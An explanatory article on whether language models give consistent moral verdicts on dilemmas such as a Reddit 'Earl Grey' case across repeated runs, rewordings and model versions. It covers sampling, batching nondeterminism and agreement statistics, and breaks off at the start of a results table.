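# Stability of language models' ethical judgements over repeated evaluation and rewording

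## What is measured when a model answers a moral question twice

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chatbots on these models, and people ask the chatbots moral questions. A model's verdict is the moral conclusion it gives on a case, such as "acceptable" or "wrong". Researchers who study the stability of ethical judgements test whether the verdict stays the same when someone repeats the question in the same words, rewords it, asks for a different answer format, asks again months later, or asks a newer version of the model.

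A verdict can change by chance, because a sentence was reworded, or because the whole model was replaced. The changed verdict looks the same in each case, so telling the causes apart requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) discusses a dilemma from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. The narrator's girlfriend of three years suffers severe anxiety after caffeine. When she asks for a cup of Earl Grey, the narrator asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her into changing her mind. She feels judged, and worries that she could no longer talk to the narrator if the anxiety came. Whether it was wrong to question her is a close call, and the four models tested in the paper did not all agree on it even in the original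 wording.

### How a prompt becomes a verdict

The software around the model first splits the user's text, the prompt, into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, comes next. After "The study found that", for example, a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students" and smaller shares to thousands of others (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the model again to get probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer or the text reaches a length limit.

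The model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has set, determine the probabilities. They do not determine the pick. The software could always take the most probable token, but as Barolo explains, this makes for dull and repetitive text, so most systems sample instead: they draw a token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how much chance enters each draw. If the model gives token *w* the probability *p(w)*, sampling at temperature *T* uses

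$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as they were. Below 1 the likely tokens gain at the expense of the unlikely ones, and above 1 the differences shrink.

Suppose a model must answer the tea dilemma in one word, and assigns a probability of 70% to "acceptable" and 30% to "wrong". At a temperature of 0.4, the setting van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, the split becomes 89 to 11. At 0.2 it is nearly 99 to 1, and at 2 it is about 60 to 40. "Acceptable" remains more likely at each of these temperatures, but the model answers "wrong" more or less often. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that every token keeps some probability, so lowering the temperature never quite eliminates the less likely verdict. Some systems also exclude the least likely tokens before sampling,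 but two plausible verdicts will normally both remain.

Most answers are much longer than one word, and each token the model draws affects the ones that follow. An explanation of the tea dilemma that opens with the word "controlling" will probably go on to blame the narrator, unlike one that opens with "caring". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* notes that if each draw had a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, a 500-token answer would almost certainly contain at least one, and the rest of the answer would build on it.

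So the quantity of interest is the total probability of all the answers that end in a given verdict. For a prompt *x* and a verdict *v*,

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_{r \,\in\, R_v} P(r \mid x)$$

where *R<sub>v</sub>* is the set of all possible responses that express *v*, and the probability of each response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Nobody can add up that sum, because there are too many possible responses, and many providers do not disclose token probabilities anyway. The practical way round is to ask many times and count. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes how Scherrer and colleagues did this in earlier work on moral cases with two possible actions, averaging over several question templates and both orders of the options.

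A single answer is one draw from this distribution. If the model clears the narrator with probability 0.7, a person who asks once has a 30% chance of getting the opposite verdict, and may not be able to tell from the reply whether it is the model's more common verdict.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between repeated answers but does not eliminate it. Anthropic has warned developers that even at 0.0 the results are not fully deterministic. A zero-temperature answer also hides how close the model came to giving a different one, since a 51 to 49 split and a 99 to 1 split would both produce the same word. Many recent models do not let users set the temperature to zero. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the documentation for an Anthropic model launched in June 2026, the model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no setting, and users cannot switch off its reasoning,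 the intermediate text it generates before the answer. A forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an OpenAI error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and accepts only the default of 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists OpenAI's reasoning models as generally taking no sampling settings, with GPT-5.2 an exception when its reasoning is off.

### Five ways of asking again

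A scenario is one moral case, such as the tea dilemma, however it is worded. A form is one wording of a scenario together with one answer format, such as the original Reddit post followed by a request to choose among five labels. A run is one request made with no memory of earlier requests. Typing "are you sure?" into the same chat does not make a second run, because the first answer has become part of the prompt. A round is a full pass through a set of scenarios on one date, for comparison with a pass on another date.

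| What the questioner does | What stays the same | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the identical prompt again | Scenario, form, model | The random draw |
| Sends a paraphrase | Scenario, answer format, model | Wording; the draw |
| Asks for another kind of answer | Scenario, text of the story, model | Answer options or instructions; the draw |
| Uses the same model name two months later | Scenario, form, name | Possibly the weights and the software around them; the draw |
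| Moves to the next version | Scenario, form | The weights, often the available settings; the draw |

Every comparison includes random variation from sampling. If someone sends the Reddit post on Monday and a paraphrase on Tuesday and gets two different verdicts, they cannot tell from those two answers whether the new wording or the new random draw caused the change. The identical prompt comes first because it shows how much change to expect when only the random draw differs. That amount is not negligible. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that three identical requests produced differing verdicts in roughly 4 to 13% of cases, depending on the model.

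A paraphrase gives the model different tokens, and so different probabilities from the first word of its answer, even though a human reader may see the same case. It is hard to decide which changes leave the case the same. Changing "my girlfriend and I" to "a person and their girlfriend" in the tea dilemma keeps the facts, but adding that all the narrator's friends approved arguably does not, since a reasonable judge might give the friends' opinion some weight.

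The answer format can change while the story stays the same word for word. The questioner can ask for a label, a number from 1 to 7, or advice, and can ask for the explanation before or after the verdict. The order matters because a model that explains first draws its label from both the story and its own explanation, rather than from the story alone. If the questioner asks for advice, a person or a second model then has to decide which verdict the reply amounts to, and may get it wrong.

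Returning to the same model name after two months is the least clear of the five, because the name can be either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a model identifier that the provider says always points to the same weights. An alias is a name that the provider may point at an updated model. OpenAI offers developers an alias called chat-latest, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on 24 June and 6 August 2026. A researcher who sent it the tea dilemma on 10 June and again on 10 August would have reached two different models. Between those dates, OpenAI also changed the alias's description from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT to the latest model available to paying Plus and Pro users.

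A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to a newer one. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Google changes the model behind its "latest" names with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and promises only that its "stable" models "usually don't change". In a 2023 statement quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI said it offers snapshots because a new model may improve on most measures but get worse at some tasks, so developers may want to stay with the old one.

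A snapshot fixes a model's weights but not the serving layer, the provider's software and hardware that run the model and apply settings around it. Anthropic says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change over time, and that updates to them occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour even though the weights stay the same. Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027, after which outside researchers will no longer be able to repeat a round of testing on it through OpenAI.

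A new version at least has a new name. Its weights differ from the old version's, and a like-for-like comparison may not be possible even in principle. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* warn that thinking time, the amount of reasoning a model does before replying, is not directly comparable across models. Chatbot users may also be switched to a new version without choosing it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 models. Someone who discussed the tea with GPT-5.1 in February and returned to the chat in April therefore got an answer from a later model.

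All five comparisons test reliability, which is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is how well the measurement captures what its users claim it measures. A model that sided with whoever told the story would clear the narrator every time, and would clear the girlfriend just as dependably if she were the one asking. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) documents this gap between reliability and validity in a model whose verdicts became steadier when the options were reordered but did not become more independent of the storyteller.

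### Who relies on a single answer

People who take moral advice from chatbots mostly ask once. Some of them rate the advice as comparable to human counsel or more trustworthy, according to work that van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite. A friend who had nearly given the opposite advice would probably mention it, but a chatbot may not. Someone who sees only one reply has little reason to suspect that asking again could produce a different one.

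The problem arises when researchers give a model a questionnaire and report its values from the result. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to this in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024). He argued that one cannot really declare a model biased if its answers change when the question is rephrased or translated, because we expect a biased person to behave similarly in a variety of circumstances. This standard may be a little too strict. A model that clears the narrator in seven runs out of ten does lean one way, though it would be odd to call that a settled view. "Stance" is a useful word for a model's underlying leaning on a scenario. Measuring it takes many runs and several forms of the question, so a questionnaire filled in once is not enough.

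For developers and auditors, the main problem is that an alias can point to different models on different dates. An auditor who tested chat-latest in early June tested the model it pointed to then. A company that cites the result in August for a product running on the same alias is citing a test of a different model. Applying an earlier result is much safer with a snapshot, although it still assumes that changes to the serving layer have not affected the answers.

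Studies of moral judgement, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva observe, tend to use a single setup and treat the resulting verdict as a property of the model. Some studies do repeat their questions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, puts each question to each model ten times because the models are stochastic, and *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asks five times under identical settings, at a temperature of 0.2. This is a clear improvement on asking once, but it addresses only random variation in sampling, and how well it does so depends on the temperature. On the one-word version of the tea dilemma, a model whose verdicts split 70 to 30 at a temperature of 1 would give five matching verdicts about 17% of the time at that temperature, and about 93% of the time at 0.2.

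## Repeating the identical question

Repeating an identical prompt can produce different text, and possibly a different verdict, even if the developer fixes the seed or sets the temperature to zero. The seed is the number from which the software generates its "random" draws, so fixing it makes the same draws come up each time. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The text can still change under either setting because the scores themselves can differ slightly between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats random sampling and shifting scores as separate problems. Fixing the seed addresses the first, while the second requires changes to the software that serves the model.

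### How a busy server can change an answer

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's score for each candidate token, called a logit, is computed with a great many additions, and a different order can change its last digits.

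*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the order of additions varies mainly because of batching. A server handles requests from many users together, and its software picks an order of additions that suits the size of the batch. That size depends on how many other people are using the service at the time, which a user can neither see nor control. In a close enough case, a model's verdict on whether it was wrong to ask about the Earl Grey can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that thousands of units on a graphics chip (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. The article argues that this is mostly irrelevant, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times returns exactly the same result each time, and the computations that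 produce a model's next token generally avoid the kind of addition that depends on which unit finishes first.

To measure this effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". When He replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the replacement routines increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

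The effect can also occur without the unpredictable traffic of a public server. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one fixed prompt at temperature zero, run alone and in batches of several sizes. The output from a batch of eight copies diverged from the solo answer at token 58, while batches of 32 and 128 reproduced the solo answer exactly. One prompt cannot establish how often this happens, but the result shows that divergence does not always increase with batch size.

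Differences this small can change the chosen token only if two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the tie has to be. They ran a small model on the same passages alone and in a batch of 32, and compared its top-scoring token at 32,640 positions. Batching changed 62 of those tokens (0.19%). In all 62 cases, the two leading logits had been less than 0.05 apart, which corresponds to a split of about 51 to 49 between the two tokens. Running the passages alone a second time changed no tokens. In a further comparison of number formats, 320 tokens changed with bfloat16, a coarse format that many deployed models use, compared with 45 for a finer 16-bit format and none for 32-bit numbers.

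A one-word verdict at temperature zero should therefore stay the same unless the two labels are nearly tied in probability. An answer that opens with a long explanation has many more points at which two runs can diverge. If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one changed token. Most changes will be as harmless as the one about Feynman's birthplace, but a few, like the choice between "caring" and "controlling", may reverse the verdict.

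Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025) found the effect largest in reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. They ran four models at temperature zero in twelve setups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a 30-problem mathematics contest, one reasoning model's accuracy varied between setups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with under 2 points for the two non-reasoning models. The variation on that test disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. The size of the effect may not carry over to moral verdicts, because a single slip in mathematics can lose the right answer, but the same mechanism should apply.

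The same rounding differences exist above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that they can alter token probabilities and therefore which tokens a system samples, even with a fixed seed. They probably matter little for estimating how often a model gives a verdict, since the randomness of sampling would hide a shift from, say, 70.0% to 70.1%.

Repeated runs at temperature zero are also weaker evidence of stability than they seem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found exactly the same pattern of changes with batches of 16, 32 and 64, and concluded that the variation comes from a small set of possible computations. Ten requests sent within one quiet minute may all follow the same computation and agree, which would show very little about an eleventh sent at a busy hour. Sampling at a temperature above zero is a better way to measure how strongly a model favours an answer.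 For benchmarks in general, Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend running the test several times with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars.

### Putting a number on disagreement

Self-disagreement is how often two runs of the identical prompt give different verdicts. Suppose a model answers "acceptable" with probability *p* and "wrong" the rest of the time. Two independent runs disagree if the first clears the narrator and the second does not, or the other way round:

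$$D(p) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

At *p* = 0.9, two runs disagree 18% of the time. This is nearly double the 10% chance of the rarer verdict, because either run can produce it. The disagreement rate is 42% at *p* = 0.7 and reaches its maximum of 50% at *p* = 0.5. If there are more than two possible verdicts, the formula becomes one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. A model that answers "acceptable" 80% of the time, answers "wrong" 15% of the time and refuses 5% of the time gives different verdicts in 33.5% of pairs of runs.

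Because *p* is unknown, researchers estimate self-disagreement as the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If nine runs clear the narrator and one does not, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20%. Putting 0.9 into the formula would give 18%, which is slightly too low on average because small samples tend to show less disagreement than the model would over many runs. Disagreement also rises with the number of runs compared. The chance that three runs are not unanimous is 3*p*(1−*p*), or 27% at *p* = 0.9, so a published figure means little without the number of runs compared. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 4 to 13%, for instance, comes from comparing three runs.

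Very different patterns across scenarios can also produce the same average. A self-disagreement of 18% could come from a model that splits 90 to 10 on every scenario, or from one that is unanimous on 64% of scenarios and splits 50 to 50 on the rest. The second model's verdicts would be dependable on most scenarios and worthless on the others. Users need to know about this difference, and a study that reports only the average omits it.

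Entropy is another measure of how spread out the verdicts are. For a prompt *x*,

$$H(x) = -\sum_v P(v \mid x)\,\log P(v \mid x)$$

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same verdict, and highest when all verdicts are equally likely. The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the unit is the bit, and an even split between two verdicts has an entropy of 1. With natural logarithms the same split comes to 0.69.

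| Split between two verdicts | Self-disagreement | Entropy in bits | Entropy with natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 90 to 10 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 80 to 20 | 32% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 1 | 0.69 |

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, introduced entropy as a measure for moral scenarios. They gave 28 models a choice between two actions in each of 1,367 scenarios. About half of these were ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die, and the rest had an obvious answer, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian. They put each scenario in six forms and ran each form ten times for the ambiguous scenarios and five times for the obvious ones, at a temperature of 1.

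The researchers defined entropy at two levels. Action entropy measures how much a model's verdicts vary on a single form of the question. Marginal action entropy pools the verdicts across all the forms, so it also picks up the effect of wording. A model that always answers "acceptable" to one form and "wrong" to another has an action entropy of zero on each, and a marginal action entropy of 1 bit over the two. Comparing the two levels helped explain why several small models had looked uncertain even on obvious scenarios. Three small OpenAI models were quite certain within each form but contradicted themselves between forms. Some small models from Google and BigScience, an open research project, were fairly consistent between forms but uncertain within each one.

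On the ambiguous scenarios, seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had an average marginal action entropy of 0.7, which the paper equates to a split of roughly 80 to 20. This conversion is correct only if entropy is measured in bits, because with natural logarithms the maximum for two verdicts is about 0.69.

Five runs are few for estimating entropy. A model with *p* = 0.9 gives five identical verdicts 59% of the time, which makes its estimated entropy zero. Refusals can raise the estimate instead. When a model gave no valid answer in any run of a form, Scherrer and colleagues assigned each action a probability of one half, so a model that consistently refuses gets the same score on that form as one that is equally likely to choose either action.

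Percentages of agreement have a further weakness, which is that some agreement would occur by luck. Suppose someone puts 200 scenarios to a model twice, and the model answers "acceptable" to 180 of them each time:

| | Second run: acceptable | Second run: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First run: acceptable** | 165 | 15 |
| **First run: wrong** | 15 | 5 |

The runs agree on 170 of the 200 scenarios, or 85%, which sounds good. But a program that ignored the scenarios and answered "acceptable" at random 90% of the time would agree with itself 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard chance-corrected score, measures how much of the possible improvement over luck the runs achieved:

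$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$$

Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low in the table because, of the 20 scenarios the model condemned the first time, it condemned only 5 the second time. If the model had split its verdicts evenly between "acceptable" and "wrong", chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.7.

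Kappa can be low even for a consistent model if the scenarios are so one-sided that nearly all its answers are the same, so it helps to report percent agreement as well. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) reports both percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two runs. It studies models as automated judges, which label another model's output as harmful or harmless, for example, rather than models answering moral dilemmas, and it measures how stable the labels are over repeated runs at temperature zero. The test items were chosen to have similar numbers of positive and negative labels, so that chance agreement is near 50% and a judge cannot score highly by giving nearly every item the same label.

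### Subtracting the noise from a comparison

The flip rate is the share of scenarios whose verdict differs between two wordings. The raw rate includes disagreements that would have occurred without any change of wording. Once researchers know how often a model disagrees with itself when asked the identical question, they can make a simple correction to remove those disagreements from the rate.

Suppose a model answers "acceptable" with probability *p* on the original tea post and probability *q* on a paraphrase. One run of each will disagree with probability

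$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq$$

The two forms have self-disagreements of 2*p*(1−*p*) and 2*q*(1−*q*), and the average of these is *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*². Subtracting the average from the disagreement between forms leaves

$$(p + q - 2pq) - (p + q - p^2 - q^2) = p^2 - 2pq + q^2 = (p-q)^2$$

If a model gives one of two possible verdicts with probability *p* = 0.9 on the original question and *q* = 0.6 on the paraphrase, a run of each will disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 0.18 and two runs of the paraphrase with probability 0.48, which average 0.33. The cross-wording rate exceeds this average by 0.09, which is (*p* − *q*)². A researcher who asked each form once would report a flip rate of 42% and might attribute all of it to the wording, although 33 of those 42 percentage points would occur without any rewording.

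The corrected figure is a squared difference, so its square root is easier to interpret. In this example, the square root is 30 points, which is how far the paraphrase moved the probability. Averaging the corrected figure over many scenarios gives the mean squared shift. With more than two verdicts, the same subtraction gives half the sum of the squared differences in each verdict's probability.

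The correction requires at least two runs of each form, because a single run can't show how much answers vary between runs. The result for a single scenario will be very rough and may well be negative. Negative values should stay in the average, since replacing them with zeros would leave only the upward errors and overstate the effect of wording. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is reasonable for random sampling but doubtful for a burst of requests at temperature zero.

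The corrected figure can be positive even when the model's more common verdict stays the same. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6, "acceptable" is the more common verdict on both forms. With *p* = 0.65 and *q* = 0.35, the more common verdict changes, but the corrected figure is 0.09 in both cases. The two shifts are equal as measures of how far wording moves a model, but very different for a user who needs to know which verdict to expect. Studies should therefore report both probabilities alongside the corrected figure.

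### What recent retests found

Some models rarely change their answer to a repeated moral question. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) needed to know which side of each moral question a model favoured before having the models debate it. They asked four models each question six times at default settings and calculated the entropy of the responses. Average entropy was 0.0106 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.0119 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.0124 for GPT-4o and 0.0207 for OpenAI's o3. The maximum possible was about 1.10, using natural logarithms and three response categories (two answers and refusal).

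One can work backwards from these averages to the verdicts. Six runs that split five to one have an entropy of 0.4506, which matches the highest value the paper gives for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average over the 145 scenarios the study kept fits four scenarios with that split and unanimous verdicts on the other 141. The averages for Claude and Gemini each fit three varying scenarios, and o3's fits five, including one where its answers split three, two and one. Self-disagreement was therefore between about 0.8 and 1.6%.

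These rates are probably lower than users would see on hard cases. The researchers started with 300 questions and discarded more than half because at least one of the four models changed its stance after a paraphrase. If a model is sensitive to a question's wording, it is quite likely to change its answer between identical runs too. Many of the remaining scenarios were easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim false certifications or whether a judge should take a bribe. The prompt also told the models to take a clear stance in no more than 50 words, which left little room for their explanations to vary. The paper calls its measure marginal action entropy, but because it repeats a single prompt, the measure matches what Scherrer and colleagues called action entropy.

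Answers can shift by smaller amounts when a retest asks for a rating. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing on a five-point scale, from "Not at all wrong" to "Extremely wrong", and to justify each rating in a sentence. They did this five times within five hours, with the descriptions in a different order each time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which compares how much ratings differ between descriptions with how much each description's rating changes between repetitions. A value of 1 would mean that the differences between the descriptions' ratings were the same in every repetition. GPT-4 had the highest value, 0.77, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest, 0.51.

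The paper also reports much higher figures, between 0.84 and 0.94, for a score called Cronbach's alpha. This does not amount to separate good news. Alpha measures the reliability of the average of all five ratings, and one can calculate it from the single-rating figure *r*:

$$\alpha = \frac{5r}{1 + 4r}$$

For GPT-4, *r* = 0.767 gives 0.943, and for Gemini, *r* = 0.505 gives 0.836, matching the values in the paper. The lower number in each pair applies to a user who asks once, because they get the reliability of a single rating.

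Gemini's intraclass correlation was only 0.05 for violations of loyalty, while Grok 3's was 0.90 for violations of sanctity, which concern purity and disgust. A low value can mean that the ratings changed a lot between repetitions, or that the model rated all the loyalty violations about the same, so that even small changes were large compared with the differences between them. A one-sided set of scenarios lowers kappa in much the same way. Oliver and colleagues describe the study as a retest of the models' moral explanations, but these coefficients come from the ratings. For the one-sentence justifications, they report that the language fitted the type of wrongdoing in 62 to 76% of cases, but a justification could fit the type each time and still give a different reason.

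The study also changed the order of the 90 descriptions between repetitions. Each repetition began with instructions and then went through all the descriptions in a chat window, so earlier ratings were apparently in the model's context when it gave later ones, and reordering changed which ratings came earlier. The paper reports a temperature of zero, but the researchers used the public chat websites, which do not normally offer that setting. The instability may therefore come partly from ordinary sampling and partly from the order of the descriptions.

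### Asking people again

People also change their answers when a moral question is repeated. In one online study, 288 participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate six dilemmas in which someone could save five people by causing the death of a sixth, then rated them again 6 to 8 days later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. About half of the ratings (49%) changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the action to opposing it or the reverse. A model that gave one answer 92% of the time and the opposite answer 8% of the time on every dilemma would change sides between two askings at about the same rate.

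Most of these changes do not seem to have come from reflection. The psychologists surveyed the participants a third time after another 6 to 8 days, reasoning that someone who had thought the matter through would keep the new opinion. But people who had changed their rating between the first two surveys had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas after thinking about them or discussing them with others.

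In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which patient should receive the only available kidney. They faced the same cases in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. On average, they changed 10 to 18% of their answers to the controversial cases, though individuals varied a great deal. They changed answers more often when they found a decision difficult and when they took longer over it.

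These figures are not directly comparable with the ones for models. A person who answers again after a week may remember the first answer and try to be consistent, whereas a model in a new run has no memory of the last one. The psychologists in the six-dilemma study changed the characters' names between the first two waves to make participants less likely to rely on memory.

A person's two answers are also a week apart. By the second, they may be tired, in a different mood, or fresh from an argument with a friend about this sort of case. A human retest therefore mixes momentary randomness with real changes in the person. Fully separating the two would require asking someone twice in exactly the same state, with the first answer erased. This is impossible with people, but rerunning a model does roughly this. Testing the model again at a later date, when its weights or serving layer may have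 changed, is closer to a human retest.

The correlations for people and models also measure different things. The 0.66 for people compares participants with one another: it is high if those who most favoured sacrificing one person in the first week were still the most in favour in the second. The 0.51 to 0.77 from Oliver and colleagues compares descriptions with one another within a single model. A model could score high because some acts were obviously much worse than others, which would not raise the human figure. The human figure falls within the range for models, but this is not evidence that models and people are equally steady.

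### Taking a vote

A developer who wants steadier verdicts can run the prompt several times and keep the majority verdict. Carro and colleagues similarly took the most common of five answers as each model's stance. If a single run clears the narrator with probability *p*, the probability that a majority of three runs does is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1−*p*). At *p* = 0.9 that is 0.972, and two separate three-run votes would disagree 5.4% of the time, compared with 18% for two single runs.

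| Chance of "acceptable" in one run | Disagreement between two single runs | Between two votes of 3 | Between two votes of 5 | Between two votes of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 5% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 34% | 27% | 14% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting helps most where the model was already fairly steady. When its answers split 90 to 10, votes of three runs each bring disagreement down to 5%. At 60 to 40, reaching that level would take about 90 runs per vote, and on an even split no number of runs will help. The table also assumes independent runs. At temperature zero, many runs may repeat the same computation, so a vote of eleven runs could be no more reliable than a vote of two or three independent ones.

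A majority vote over repeated runs settles on the model's most common verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. It also hides how close the result was, which can mislead someone comparing wordings. Suppose the model clears the narrator 55% of the time on one wording and 45% on another. The difference is only 10 points, and most people would call both a toss-up. But with 101 runs per vote, the majority would clear the narrator about 84% of the time on the first wording and 16% on the second, so a small shift would usually look like a complete change of verdict. Reporting the count with the verdict, such as 56 to 45, would show readers how close the vote was.

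## Rewording the question and retelling the case

A paraphrase test measures how often a model's verdict changes when the wording of a case changes but the facts do not. The researcher has to allow for the model giving different verdicts on the same wording, and also has to decide whether the reworded case is still the same case.

### How a paraphrase test works

The researcher first chooses scenarios, and this choice affects how stable a model looks. Almost any recent model will look steady on obvious wrongs and erratic on close calls like the tea dilemma. It helps to include both kinds, and to run the original wording several times first to find out which cases are close.

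A test may need thousands of rewordings, so researchers usually have another language model write them, with instructions on what to leave alone. For example, when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva wanted a trivial detail changed, they told the model that it could change the time of day or the weather but not relationships, intentions or outcomes. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rewording and left it out of the judging, in case it responded differently to text in its own style.

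The third step is to check that the paraphrase keeps the morally relevant facts. In the tea dilemma, the narrator has seen the girlfriend have caffeine "on many occasions" and then suffer "debilitating anxiety". A model trying to be concise might write "My girlfriend sometimes feels anxious after tea", which leaves out how often the anxiety comes and how bad it is. Those were the narrator's reasons for asking whether she was sure. A paraphrase can also add a fact, as when "trying to nudge her" becomes "pressing her", which makes the narrator's behaviour worse. If a model blames the narrator more after either change, it has judged a different case, and its new verdict may be reasonable.

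Real rewordings contain slips like this. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts, an ex had told the narrator to keep a gaming chair, but the third-person version changes the "ex" to "their partner". Larger changes can also be easy to miss when two dilemmas fit a similar summary. In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play an android. One dilemma weighed another android against information that could save a human, while a second required killing another android to obtain such information. Both could be loosely described as trading an android for information that protects people, but GPT-4o put human interests first in all 118 samples of the first and in only 22.9% of samples of the second.

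According to research reviewed in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), human judgements also depend on how directly someone causes a harm, how close the people involved are, how emotional the description is and how it frames the outcome. A check of a reworded case should therefore cover these features as well as missing facts. Software that scores how similar two texts are can discard bad paraphrases, but it may miss a single changed word that matters. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) deliberately made such changes, keeping most of each scenario's wording but altering its meaning, to test whether human ratings would move more than the models'.

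People therefore need to read at least a sample. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten posts and agreed that all 100 kept the core conflict. The failure rate in the full set of roughly 32,000 could still be as high as about 3%. The reviewers agreed much less about unintended changes. One found them in 19 posts and the other in 8, and the agreement figures imply that only one post was on both lists. The paper describes the disagreements as minor, such as shifts in tone.

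Finally, the researcher runs each form several times and compares how often the model's judgement flips between forms with how often it flips between runs of the same form, using the squared-difference correction. It is also better to use several rewordings of each scenario, since any one may be odd in a way nobody noticed.

### Small edits to 2,939 Reddit posts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts date from January to March 2025. The four models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Each model judged every original post three times, and its most common verdict became the reference. The model then judged eleven rewritten versions once each, for a total of 129,156 judgements.

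Three of the eleven were surface edits that removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. Two changed the point of view, and six added a cue meant to shift the blame one way or the other. The last three columns of the table give the share of verdicts that differed from the reference.

| Model | Posts where three runs of the original were not unanimous | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues |
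|---|---|---|---|---|
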